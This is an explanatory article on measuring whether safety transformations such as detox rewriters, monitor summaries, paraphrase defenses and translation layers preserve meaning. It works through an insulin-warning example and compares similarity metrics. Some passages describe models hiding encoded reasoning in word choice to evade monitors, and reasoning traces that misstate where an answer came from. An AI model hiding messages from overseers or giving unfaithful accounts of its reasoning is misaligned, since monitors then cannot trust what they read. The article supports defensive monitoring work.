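# Measuring whether a safety transformation changed what a text says

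## What safety transformations are and how they change meaning

A safety transformation is an automatic change made to a text for a safety purpose. Companies rewrite texts to keep abuse away from users, summarize long records to make them short enough to check, paraphrase texts to break up hidden messages, and translate them so that one filter can cover many languages. The original text is called the source, and the changed text is called the output. People who act on the output often haven't read the source, so a mistake can go unnoticed unless someone measures how much of the meaning was preserved.

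### Four kinds of transformation

A rewriter replaces offensive wording and passes on the rest. The game platform Roblox added one to its in-game chat in March 2026. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might become "Hurry up!". The older filter replaced a blocked message with hash marks, so a player whose friend swore while warning of a monster saw only the marks. Other players use the rewritten messages to decide what to do next. Researchers call the same task detoxification. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which entrants rewrote toxic posts in 15 languages while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. The organizers limited the task to posts that had some neutral content besides the offensive wording. A message that is only a threat would have no harmless content to preserve.

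A summarizer condenses text for a monitor, a person or model that reads another model's text or actions and flags misconduct. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It reduces each exchange between a user and Claude to a few hundred tokens (word fragments), then summarizes many of those summaries into a report on one user's behavior. A single request to click a button on a website looks innocent, but hundreds of them may reveal a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Safety staff read the report, check the exchanges it cites, and decide whether to warn or ban the user. Other summarizers condense a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

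A paraphrase defense rewords a model's text to destroy signals hidden in the choice of words. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained a model to encode the result of a reasoning step in its opening sentence. Each of 18 election years had its own stock introduction, and "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. Rewording that sentence as "Let me think this over first" keeps most of its meaning but removes the code. The main reader of the reworded text is the model itself, which continues from it and bases its answer on it, though a monitor may read it too. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, accordingly measure the useful information in a text by how much that information improves its readers' decisions.

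A translation layer translates a text into a language that a classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "toxic", handles well. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta and two universities translated comments from languages such as Spanish into English and ran English classifiers on the result. In 13 of 16 languages, this method beat classifiers that worked in the original language but had been trained on a different kind of text. However, slurs and taboos often lack a direct equivalent, and if the translator picks a milder word, the classifier judges a milder comment than the original.

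### One warning and two rewrites

Suppose a nurse leaves colleagues a message at ten in the morning, on a hospital chat with a rewriter that removes insults. The rewriter could produce either of two outputs.

- **Source:** "Don't give that idiot insulin again before 6 pm, 40 units nearly killed him."
- **Rewrite A:** "Please wait until 6 pm to give him insulin again. A 40-unit dose almost killed him."
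- **Rewrite B:** "Don't give that man insulin again before 6 am, 40 units nearly killed him."

Both rewrites remove the insult. Rewrite A keeps the time, the dose and the reason for the warning, while Rewrite B moves the time by twelve hours. A colleague who reads Rewrite B at noon may think the ban ended that morning and give the insulin at once, or may wait until the next morning and give it twelve hours late.

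Yet rewrite B looks far more like the source, because it keeps twelve of the source's fourteen words in their original places, while rewrite A keeps seven and rearranges them. A measure that rewards shared wording will therefore score B, the dangerous output, higher than A.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test set of 500 rewrites. For each source sentence, they made one rewrite that changed the style heavily but kept the content, and another that changed the style lightly but introduced an error. In one source sentence, the president of China has lunch with the Brazilian president, while in the lightly edited version he has lunch with the Brazilian first lady. Several popular measures of how similar two texts are showed little or no relation to human judgments on this set.

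### Substitution, deletion and insertion

A licensed change is one the transformation is meant to make, such as removing "idiot". Semantic drift is any difference in content that the transformation's designers did not intend, such as turning 6 pm into 6 am. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) sorts such differences into three forms.

Substitution changes information. In their example, a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 cats and 200 dogs. The "6 am" in rewrite B is the same kind of error. Deletion drops information, as when "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it", or when the insulin message loses its dose. Insertion adds information, as when a trip last week becomes a trip to Alaska last week, or when the insulin message gains a remark about the patient's failing kidneys.

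These forms affect support, the share of the output's claims that the source backs, and coverage, the share of the source's required claims that remain in the output. Insertion lowers support, and deletion lowers coverage. Substitution lowers both. For example, rewrite B contains a claim about 6 am that the source does not back and lacks the required claim about 6 pm.

A deletion can also make the output say something the source doesn't support. If the insulin message is shortened to "Don't give that man insulin again", it contains a permanent ban that nobody ordered. Devaraj and colleagues found a case in a license text that allowed people to add short cover passages "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omitted those words, so it appeared to permit the same additions to the unmodified version.

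Additions raise a different difficulty because some of them are true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez et al. (2020) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source lacks. In one intrinsic error, a system called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article named him only as a likely rival candidate. In an extrinsic case, another system correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which the article didn't mention. Maynez et al. accept true additions that improve a summary, although over 90% of the extrinsic additions they examined were wrong. Accepting true additions is reasonable for news readers but much less suitable for a monitor, because a summary of a reasoning trace that adds a true fact attributes to the model a thought it never wrote down.

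### Small edits with large effects

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as changing "must" to "may", dropping a negation, multiplying an amount by ten, or swapping "before" and "after". Word overlap with the original averaged 93%. The study also used seven similarity scores based on learned vector representations (lists of numbers that a model computes from a text). With each score rescaled so that unrelated sentences get 0 and identical sentences get 100, the edits lowered the scores by only 2 to 4 points.

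Negation is the plainest case. Without "Don't", the nurse's warning becomes an instruction to give the insulin. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested language models on medical reports that differed by one negation, as "broken arm" and "no broken arm" do. Even the best model tended to overestimate their similarity.

A small change to a number or unit can alter the meaning just as much. Replacing "40 units" of insulin with "40 ml" changes one word, but makes the dose a hundred times larger at the usual strength.

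Hedges are words such as "may" and "suggests" that mark how sure a writer is. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave a lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding. A model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease outright. Across the paper's rewriting tasks, each of five models changed the degree of certainty in 30% to 49% of its outputs on average, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical text. One Claude model raised certainty in 20% of examples after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. The same may happen when a system summarizes its own summaries, though the experiment covered only paraphrases.

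An edit can change who did what to whom while keeping nearly every word. *ALEE* (2026), a test of vector representations across languages, calls this edit a role swap. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) points out that scores based on shared words typically rate "The cat sat on a mat" as closer to "The mat sat on a cat" than to "My cat sat on a rug". In Baral's statutes, swapping the insurer and the insured moved the 13 tested measures by an average of 3.5% of their range.

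Sometimes no single word in a text conveys intent, meaning what the writer is trying to achieve. A person who asks a model to click a button may be testing a website or defrauding an advertiser, and if a summary records the click but not the purpose, the monitor can't tell which. Rewrite A has a slight version of this problem because it turns an order into a request. Most colleagues would wait either way, but the softening might count as drift on a ward where staff treat orders and requests differently. The people who commission the rewriter have to decide whether it counts before anyone measures drift.

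### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

In research on summarization, Maynez and colleagues call a summary faithful if the input document supports it. In research on explaining models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the word for an explanation that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. "Faithful" is therefore ambiguous when applied to reasoning traces, because a trace is both a document that someone may summarize and an apparent account of how the model reached its answer.

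A model's trace might show it rejecting a 40-unit dose after considering the patient's weight, when it actually took the answer from a hint in its instructions. A summary that reports the weight check would match the trace but still mislead the monitor about where the answer came from. Comparing the two texts cannot reveal this, because neither mentions the hint. Asking people to judge the trace does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment measures only how convincing an explanation is, because people who already understood the model would not need one.

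Evidence about a model's computation has to come from the model itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) neutralized a pattern in a model's internal activity that they had linked to one step of its stated reasoning about software flaws. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralized random patterns. They treat this result as relevant to faithfulness but do not call the stated reasoning faithful.

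Semantic drift concerns only the match between one text and another. Li and colleagues warn that a company's summary of a trace may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, or add unsupported claims. Comparing the summary with the raw trace can detect all of these changes.

### The statistics behind the evidence

Researchers test a measure against human ratings or known errors. Correlation with human ratings runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently a score rises, or falls if the correlation is negative, as people's ratings rise. A correlation of 0 means no relation. Devaraj and colleagues correlated BERTScore, a similarity score that uses learned representations, with the severity people assigned to errors. The correlation was −0.75 for deletions and −0.13 for substitutions, so the score fell consistently as deletions got worse but barely changed with the severity of substitutions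 like "6 am".

Three more statistics measure how well a checker flags bad outputs. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs contain drift, and the checker flags 25 outputs, 15 of them correctly.

- Recall is the share of bad outputs that the checker flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

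Precision depends heavily on how common drift is. If only one output in a thousand contained drift, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct at the same recall and false alarm rate.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, the people who rate the texts. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pauli and colleagues obtained 0.77 for ratings of preserved content, while Belem and colleagues obtained about 0.25 when they asked which of two texts expressed more certainty. When alpha is low, the human ratings are not a firm standard for testing a measure, so its correlation with the average rating needs to be interpreted cautiously. Alpha also depends on how the analyst treats small disagreements. Baral calculated 0.10 from one set of legal ratings when every disagreement counted equally and 0.33 when neighboring grades counted as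 close.

### Where the measures come from

Most measures of preserved meaning were developed for other tasks. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, comes from machine translation, where it compares a system's translation with a human one. ROUGE, a similar count from summarization, quickly indicates whether a system's summary resembles a human one. Researchers in style transfer, the rewriting of text in a different tone, adopted such scores. They seldom had human rewrites for comparison, so they often compared the output directly with the source. Pauli and colleagues object that a score used this way cannot separate a requested change of style from an error in content. For the nurse's message, the score would fall because of the missing insult as well as the wrong time.

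## Deciding what must survive the change

Before it picks a measure, a team must write down what the rewriter may change, what must stay and what must go. Otherwise it can't tell a permitted difference, such as a missing insult, from an error, such as a wrong time.

Translators already settle this in a specification. According to *What is Translation Quality (TQ)?* (2025), the client and provider agree on it before work starts, then use it both to guide the translation and to judge it. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for a common system of grading translations, defines accuracy as conveying the source's meaning without additions, deletions or changes, except those the specification authorizes. By that definition, removing an insult such as "idiot" is an error unless the specification permits it.

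The same sentence can need opposite checks, depending on the intended change. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) discusses the sentence "i like this screen, it's just the right size". A formal version should keep the opinion, while a negative version should reverse it. A measure that rewards agreement in meaning therefore suits the formal version but penalizes a successful negative one.

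Some researchers ask only a general question instead. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of rewritten hate speech. Its makers asked a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each rewrite preserved the original's meaning. They also compared the model's answers with a similarity score, counting anything above 0.70 as the same meaning. The yes-or-no question has no definite answer for rewrite A, because it depends on whether the judge counts the insult as part of the meaning.

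### Listing and marking the claims

The first step is to identify the reader. The linguist Melby, who edited an international specification for translation projects, puts audience and purpose under the first heading of his list of things to settle. In the hospital chat, the readers are colleagues who must decide whether to give a patient insulin, when, and how much.

The team then splits the source into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own, and marks each one by asking what the reader would do if it were missing.

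| Claim in the source | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may give this patient insulin before 6 pm | Required | Stops a dose that could harm him |
| The earlier dose was 40 units | Required | Warns colleagues not to repeat it |
| That dose nearly killed him | Required | Shows how serious the warning is |
| The nurse is giving an order, not making a request | Optional | On this ward, either one stops the dose |
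| The patient is an idiot | To be removed | Affects no treatment decision |

An output may leave out an optional claim without losing coverage, but distorting one lowers its support.

The phrase "that idiot" also identifies the patient for the nurse's colleagues, so a rewriter that deletes it removes the reference to the patient along with the insult. Replacing the phrase with "him" keeps the reference clear only if the conversation concerns one man.

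The team must also decide which additions to allow. "Give him insulin at 6 pm" is worded much like the source but turns a limit into an order, because the nurse only forbade an earlier dose.

A busy chat has too many messages to mark by hand, so the specification has to name kinds of claims. *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation* (Ropers, Dale and colleagues, 2024) offers a starting list from work at Meta, which includes health and legal information, reversed meanings, instructions, names, and numbers and units.

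### Ranking errors by harm

Two outputs may each get one claim wrong and do very different damage. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe four grades of severity with penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 25 points. Applied to the nurse's message, they might work like this:

- **Neutral (0):** a difference of taste, such as "almost" for "nearly".
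- **Minor (1):** limited effect on use, such as clumsy wording that a colleague has to read twice.
- **Major (5):** a serious loss of meaning, such as dropping "nearly killed him", so that the time limit looks like routine.
- **Critical (25):** a risk of serious harm, such as "6 am", "40 ml" or a missing "Don't".

Many translation graders fail a text for a single critical error, and a safety team should do the same, because a text with a critical error can still have a high average score. Suppose a rewriter processes 5,000 words of chat, about 350 messages as short as the nurse's, and makes one critical error and no others. The error adds 25 penalty points, or 5 per thousand words, so the score is 99.5 out of 100. Lommel and colleagues give 99.5 as an example of a passing mark for legal translation.

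Similarity scores can't show which changes matter most. Ropers and colleagues tried two automatic quality scores on translations that testers had deliberately made difficult. The scores separated good translations from bad ones moderately well but did not distinguish critical errors from lesser ones. The researchers suggest this is because seriousness depends partly on what happens when someone uses the translation. For example, a change from 6 pm to 6 am matters much less in a message about a television program than in one with higher stakes.

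The grades also need precise definitions. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked language models to flag German translations with a major error and to pass those with only minor imperfections. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.33 on one collection and 0.95 on another. They describe the second collection as having less ambiguous labels and stronger cues. But many of the translation errors in it were artificial, so clearer labels probably explain only part of the gap.

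### Where style ends and content begins

Anyone who marks "idiot" for removal assumes that a rewriter can remove the insult without changing the rest. Researchers disagree about how often that is possible.

*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to separate style from content. Under the linguistic definition, content is the meaning and style is the manner of expressing it. The data-driven definition starts from two collections of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and counts whatever differs between them as style and whatever stays the same as content. The second definition suits machine learning because models learn a style from large collections of text, and many styles that linguists recognize have no such collections.

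The drawback is that a reviewer's opinion counts as style, though Jin and colleagues concede that it is closer to content. They also list toxicity as a style, alongside politeness and formality. Yet in one collection they cite, researchers used a list of restricted words to gather offensive and inoffensive Reddit sentences. If the list is the only test, a threat that contains none of those words counts as inoffensive.

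People who think style can be separated from content usually define style narrowly. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) describes a model that learns to rebuild a text from its content words and a set of simple linguistic features, so changing the features changes the style. In *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018) call something a style only if any relevant information can be expressed in it.

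Changing a text's sentiment changes its meaning. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov point out that "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy" share a style but differ in meaning. If "great" were only style, the content would be "this place has candy", and "this place has cotton candy" would preserve it perfectly.

Emotion is harder to classify. In *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) consider it unsettled whether anyone can change a text's emotion without distorting its meaning. One of their examples is a fearful sentence, "I was going to knock down a pedestrian with my car". The joyful version begins "I wanted to", which turns a near-accident into a wish to hurt someone.

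Even an edit meant to make a text neutral can alter a claim. In another of their examples, a politician "exposed as" unprincipled becomes one "described as" unprincipled. The edit turns a charge presented as fact into a report that somebody made the charge.

Weak experimental evidence suggests that style and content can't be completely separated. *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (2023) found that settings that improved style tended to worsen content preservation, and vice versa. But the paper measured content with similarity scores, which can fall when only the style changes, so the scores may have produced part of the trade-off.

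A useful specification is based on the claim rather than the attribute. It keeps a word if removing it would lose anything that could be true or false, or that would change a reader's decision. Colleagues lose nothing of that kind when "idiot" is removed, but they may when "thief" or "drunk" is. A fixed list of bad words isn't enough to decide what to keep, because the meaning of a word depends on its context. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) gives the example of "dog", which is harmless in "That is a man with a dog" and an insult in "That man is a dog".

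### Difficult cases

Suppose a nurse writes, "Don't let that drunk near the insulin again." The word "drunk" insults a colleague and also makes an allegation that matters to patients. Replacing "that drunk" with "that nurse" loses the allegation. Saying "she had been drinking" keeps an allegation, but the rewriter has to guess whether the writer meant that day or a long-standing habit. Leaving the message unchanged and alerting a manager is safer than guessing.

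The harmful part of a threat is its message. Rewriting "Report this and I'll break your arm" as "Please don't report this" would hide the danger from the person who faces it. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes the goal of rewriting as harmless language that keeps the "original stance and intent". Those two aims conflict for a threat, because its intent is to frighten and a politely worded threat can be just as harmful. The specification should therefore exclude threats from rewriting and send them to staff.

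Whether a text's emotion must survive the change depends on who will read it. Colleagues who read "You changed my shift AGAIN" need only the complaint, but a moderator deciding whether to step into a quarrel needs to know how angry the writer is. *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024) warns that errors in translating posts about mental health can hide depression or suicidal thoughts from the people or programs looking for them. When readers need the emotion, the team should list it as a required claim, for instance "the writer sounds desperate".

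People also quote abuse to report it. If a nurse writes "The visitor called me a stupid cow", the abuse is the visitor's, and deleting it removes her complaint. "The visitor insulted me" is enough for most colleagues, but whoever investigates needs the exact words.

Softening a criticism can change the claim. Someone who writes "This pump is garbage, it stopped twice last night" is warning colleagues not to rely on the pump. Rewriting this as "This pump is not ideal" removes the rude word, but also the fact that the pump stopped twice and most of the warning. The team should require the rewrite to keep both the failures and the judgment that the pump is unreliable, and to drop only the word "garbage".

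### How the purpose changes the requirement

A rewriter like the hospital's serves people who act on the message, so it must keep every claim they need and add none.

A summarizer has to omit things, so its specification should require it to keep whatever the monitor looks for. If the monitor looks for medication errors, "A patient nearly died after 40 units of insulin" is an adequate summary of the nurse's message, even without the 6 pm limit. If the monitor looks for staff who abuse patients, the summary may drop the dose but must mention the insult, which the rewriter had to remove.

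Specifying a summary is harder when the monitor looks for misconduct nobody has foreseen. No list will cover everything, so the team should also require the summary to cite the original passages, as in Anthropic's system, where staff check the exchanges that a report cites.

A paraphrase defense should change the wording but keep the claims and the steps of reasoning, including the hedges.

A translation should keep everything, including tone. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a translation system for many languages, requires translators to render toxic language faithfully and add none. Ropers and colleagues count both added and deleted toxicity as critical errors. When testers tried to provoke mistakes in one of Meta's models, about 48% of the toxicity errors were deletions, about 25% were additions, and the rest changed the strength of the toxicity. Deletions are especially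 serious when a classifier reads the translation. Ropers and colleagues also require translations to keep the original units, so a distance in miles should stay in miles even if the readers use kilometers.

### A specification on one page

A team can use the left column of this form for any safety transformation, and the right column is filled in for the hospital's rewriter. An insult left in place isn't listed as an error of meaning because the team should count it separately, much as Pauli and colleagues rate style change and content preservation on separate scales.

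| Item | Entry for the hospital chat |
|---|---|
| Transformation | Rewrites staff messages to remove insults |
| Readers and decisions | Ward colleagues, who decide which treatment to give, when and how much |
| Required | Patient, drug, dose and unit, times, prohibitions, reported harm, degree of certainty |
| Optional | Greetings, emphasis, the difference between an order and a polite request |
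| To be removed | Insults and swearing that make no factual allegation |
| Additions allowed | None, even if true |
| Quoted abuse | Keep the fact that it happened; store the exact words for investigators |
| Not to be rewritten | Accusations: deliver unchanged and alert the ward manager. Threats: withhold and send to security |
| Critical errors | Wrong or missing patient, drug, dose, unit, time or prohibition; invented treatment instruction |
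| Major errors | Missing reason for a warning; "may" changed to "is" |
| Minor errors | Wording that slows the reader without changing a decision |
| Pass rule | No critical errors in the test sample; at most two major errors per 1,000 words |
| If in doubt | Deliver the original, because an insult does less harm than a lost warning |
| Responsible person | Head of nursing, who reviews the form after every reported incident |

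## Scores based on shared words and embeddings

Once a team has a specification, the cheapest way to compare outputs with their sources is a similarity score, which measures how alike two texts are. Some scores count shared words. Others compare embeddings, which are learned vector representations. Neither kind needs a human rater, and researchers use both widely. Lai and colleagues surveyed 45 papers on style transfer and found that BLEU, which counts shared words, was by far the most popular measure of preserved content.

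### Counting shared words

The simplest score ignores word order. Precision here means the share of the output's words that also occur in the source, and recall means the share of the source's words that also occur in the output. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The nurse's message has 14 words. Rewrite B also has 14 and shares all but "man" and "am", so its F1 is 24/28, or 0.86. Rewrite A has 16 words if "40-unit" counts as one, and it shares seven: "give", "him", "insulin", "again", "6", "pm" and "killed". (It uses "him" twice, but only one counts because the nurse's message uses it once.) Its F1 is 14/30, or 0.47.

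BLEU also takes account of word order. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4. For each length, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, the text that the output is compared with. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

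BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output, so a system can't get a high score by printing only a few words that are likely to match. With the source as the reference, rewrite B matches 12 of 14 single words, 9 of 13 pairs, 6 of 12 triples and 3 of 11 runs of four. Rewrite A matches three pairs ("6 pm", "insulin again" and "killed him") but no triple, which makes its score zero. Many programs add a small constant to avoid this.

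ROUGE is mainly a recall score. ROUGE-N divides the number of shared n-grams by the number of n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For rewrite A, that series is "give insulin again killed him", which is five of the source's 14 words.

METEOR accepts word stems and synonyms as matches, so "almost" counts as "nearly". It combines precision P and recall R with much more weight on recall, then subtracts a penalty when the matches lie scattered in many separate chunks:

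METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

Rewrite A now has eight matches in four chunks, and rewrite B has 12 matches in three.

| Score, compared with the source | Rewrite A (correct) | Rewrite B (wrong time) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word F1 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The wrong rewrite wins every time. Synonyms help rewrite A a little, but no part of these formulas makes "pm" more important than "that".

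A message delivered with the insult still in it would score higher than either rewrite, with an F1 of 1. Lai and colleagues point out that word-based scores are highest when a system has changed nothing, so a team that compares outputs with the source shouldn't aim for a high score. Comparing the output with a human-written rewrite avoids this problem, but a correct output may still score badly because its wording differs from the human's. A live chat also has no human rewrites to compare with.

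### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings are meant to recognize that two texts can mean the same thing in different words. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of the vector u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the cosine is 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. A sentence-embedding score is the cosine between one vector for the whole source and one for the whole output.

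BERTScore works token by token. A language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it. The program computes the cosine of every source token with every output token and keeps the best match for each:

- Recall R is the average, over the source's tokens, of each token's highest cosine with any output token.
- Precision P is the average, over the output's tokens, of each token's highest cosine with any source token.
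- BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Averaging limits how much one wrong word can affect the score. Suppose that each word of rewrite B is one token, that the 12 unchanged words match perfectly, and that "man" matches "idiot" with a cosine of 0.7 and "am" matches "pm" with a cosine of 0.9. Then the score is (12 + 0.7 + 0.9)/14, or 0.97. Even if "am" and "pm" had a cosine of 0, the score would fall only to 0.91. In a message of 140 words, the same mistake could lower the score by less than 0.01.

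BLEURT replaces the fixed formula with a trained model, a version of BERT that takes in two texts and predicts the rating a person would give. It was trained on millions of artificial examples as well as human judgments. In principle it could learn that a changed time is serious, but only if the ratings in its training data reflected that.

*MeaningBERT*, a 2023 study of measures for preserved meaning, argues that similarity scores such as BERTScore don't assess whether one sentence preserves another's meaning. The insulin example illustrates this problem, but for years published tests seemed to show that these scores agreed well with people's judgments.

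### Why older tests made the scores look good

*Mind the Style Gap* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025), the published version of the meta-evaluation that contrasted the Brazilian president with the first lady, explains how that happened. The researchers first collected older datasets in which people had rated the outputs of rewriting systems. The tasks included changing the sentiment of restaurant reviews, making sentences formal, simplifying text and cleaning up inappropriate arguments. The scores did well on these outputs. BERTScore had an average correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for a prompted language model.

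The researchers then tried the same scores on their new set of 500 rewrites, which covers six kinds of change. They wrote 50 samples each for sentiment and detoxification by hand, and used a model to generate 100 each for making text catchier, more polite, more persuasive and more formal. Three people rated how well each sample preserved content on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 for politeness to 0.82 for formality, so the human ratings were fairly consistent. The correlations below come from the study's preprint.

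| Measure | Older system outputs | New set, all 500 | New set, detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Prompted Llama 3 70B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is used here as a model judge. On detoxification, the task closest to what the hospital's rewriter does, BLEU tended to rise as people's ratings fell.

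Pauli and colleagues suspect that in the older data, good outputs happened to resemble their sources while bad ones did not. A typical example comes from the restaurant-review data in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*. A reviewer "would n't recommend until management works on friendliness and communication with residents". One system turned this into "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management". The output has lost most of the source's words and content, so people and BLEU both give it low scores. When a system garbles text like this, the number of shared words is a reasonable guide to how much meaning is left.

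The older datasets also contained human rewrites. These had few serious mistakes, so they couldn't show whether a score detects such mistakes. The prompted model did best on them, at 0.59, and BERTScore reached 0.45.

The new set is also biased, because its makers deliberately made wording and meaning conflict. The correlation of −0.17 shows how BLEU does when an output is fluent, thoroughly reworded and correct, or nearly identical and wrong. It doesn't predict how BLEU would do on a random day's messages. Modern language models rarely garble a sentence the way the restaurant system did, so a hospital's rewriter is likely to produce outputs more like those in the new set than those in the old ones.

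### Allowing for the requested change

One way to fix a similarity score is to remove the style words before comparing the texts. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* finds these words by training a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones and listing the words that influence it most, such as "horrible" and "marvelous". The list is kept short because hiding a content word is worse than leaving a style word in. The researchers then either deleted the listed words from both texts or masked them, replacing each with a neutral placeholder.

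Masking style words made the task easier for people, because they no longer had to decide for themselves which words counted as style. Agreement between raters, on a scale interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.17 to 0.30, which is still low. The automatic scores improved much less. The best of them was Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the word embeddings of one text must move to match those of the other. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.483 with masking and 0.475 in the other setting, a difference well inside the margin of error.

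The insulin message shows why so little changes. If the team deletes "idiot" from the source, leaving 13 words, rewrite A's F1 rises from 0.47 to 0.48 and rewrite B's from 0.86 to 0.89. The deletion removes an unfair penalty from both outputs but adds no penalty for the wrong time. Rewrite A still loses points for "wait until", which would not be on any list of insults.

Pauli and colleagues propose a likelihood score, which takes the requested change into account directly. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Give it the source x and the requested change s, for example "remove the insult", and it can estimate how expected each token of the output y is. In its general form, such a score is the average log-probability of the output's n tokens:

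score = (1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x, s) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x, s) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x, s)]

A word that fits the instruction lowers the score only slightly, even if the source didn't contain it. An unexpected error can lower it a great deal, because a logarithm has no lower limit. Suppose that, given the source and the output as far as "before 6", the model assigns "pm" a probability of 0.98 and "am" a probability of 0.001. The natural logarithms are −0.02 and −6.9, so writing "am" instead of "pm" lowers the average of a 14-token message by about half a point. The weakness is that correct but unusual wording also lowers the score, because it is improbable too. If the model assigns "Please" a probability of 0.1 as the first word of rewrite A, that word lowers the total by 2.3 before division by the number of tokens.

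On the new set, the likelihood score had a correlation of 0.57 with human judgments when it used a model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.47 with 3 billion. Both results beat every similarity score, and Pauli and colleagues report that the method agrees with human judgments better than prompting a judge model of similar size. The much larger judge still did much better. For detoxification alone, the 8-billion version reached 0.49, barely better than BLEURT.

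The method failed on sentiment. Its correlations were 0.09 and −0.11, neither distinguishable from zero, while the large judge reached 0.80. This is probably because changing sentiment requires the output to contradict part of the source, so the score has to separate requested contradictions from accidental ones. A small model may rate both as equally plausible. Removing an insult doesn't require a contradiction, but a rewriter that also softens criticism is closer to changing sentiment.

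### Negations, opposites and numbers

Embeddings represent small reversals of meaning poorly, partly because of how embedding models are trained. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. Opposites such as "before" and "after" appear in similar contexts, so they receive similar vectors. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" also have a high cosine similarity. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune embedding models on examples, written by a language model, that contrast negated or hedged sentences with plain ones.

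Embedding similarity can score a negation higher than a minor change in wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence stating that funding for a grant program "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating one of the sentences instead gives 0.98. A safety team using this score would rate the negation as the more faithful edit.

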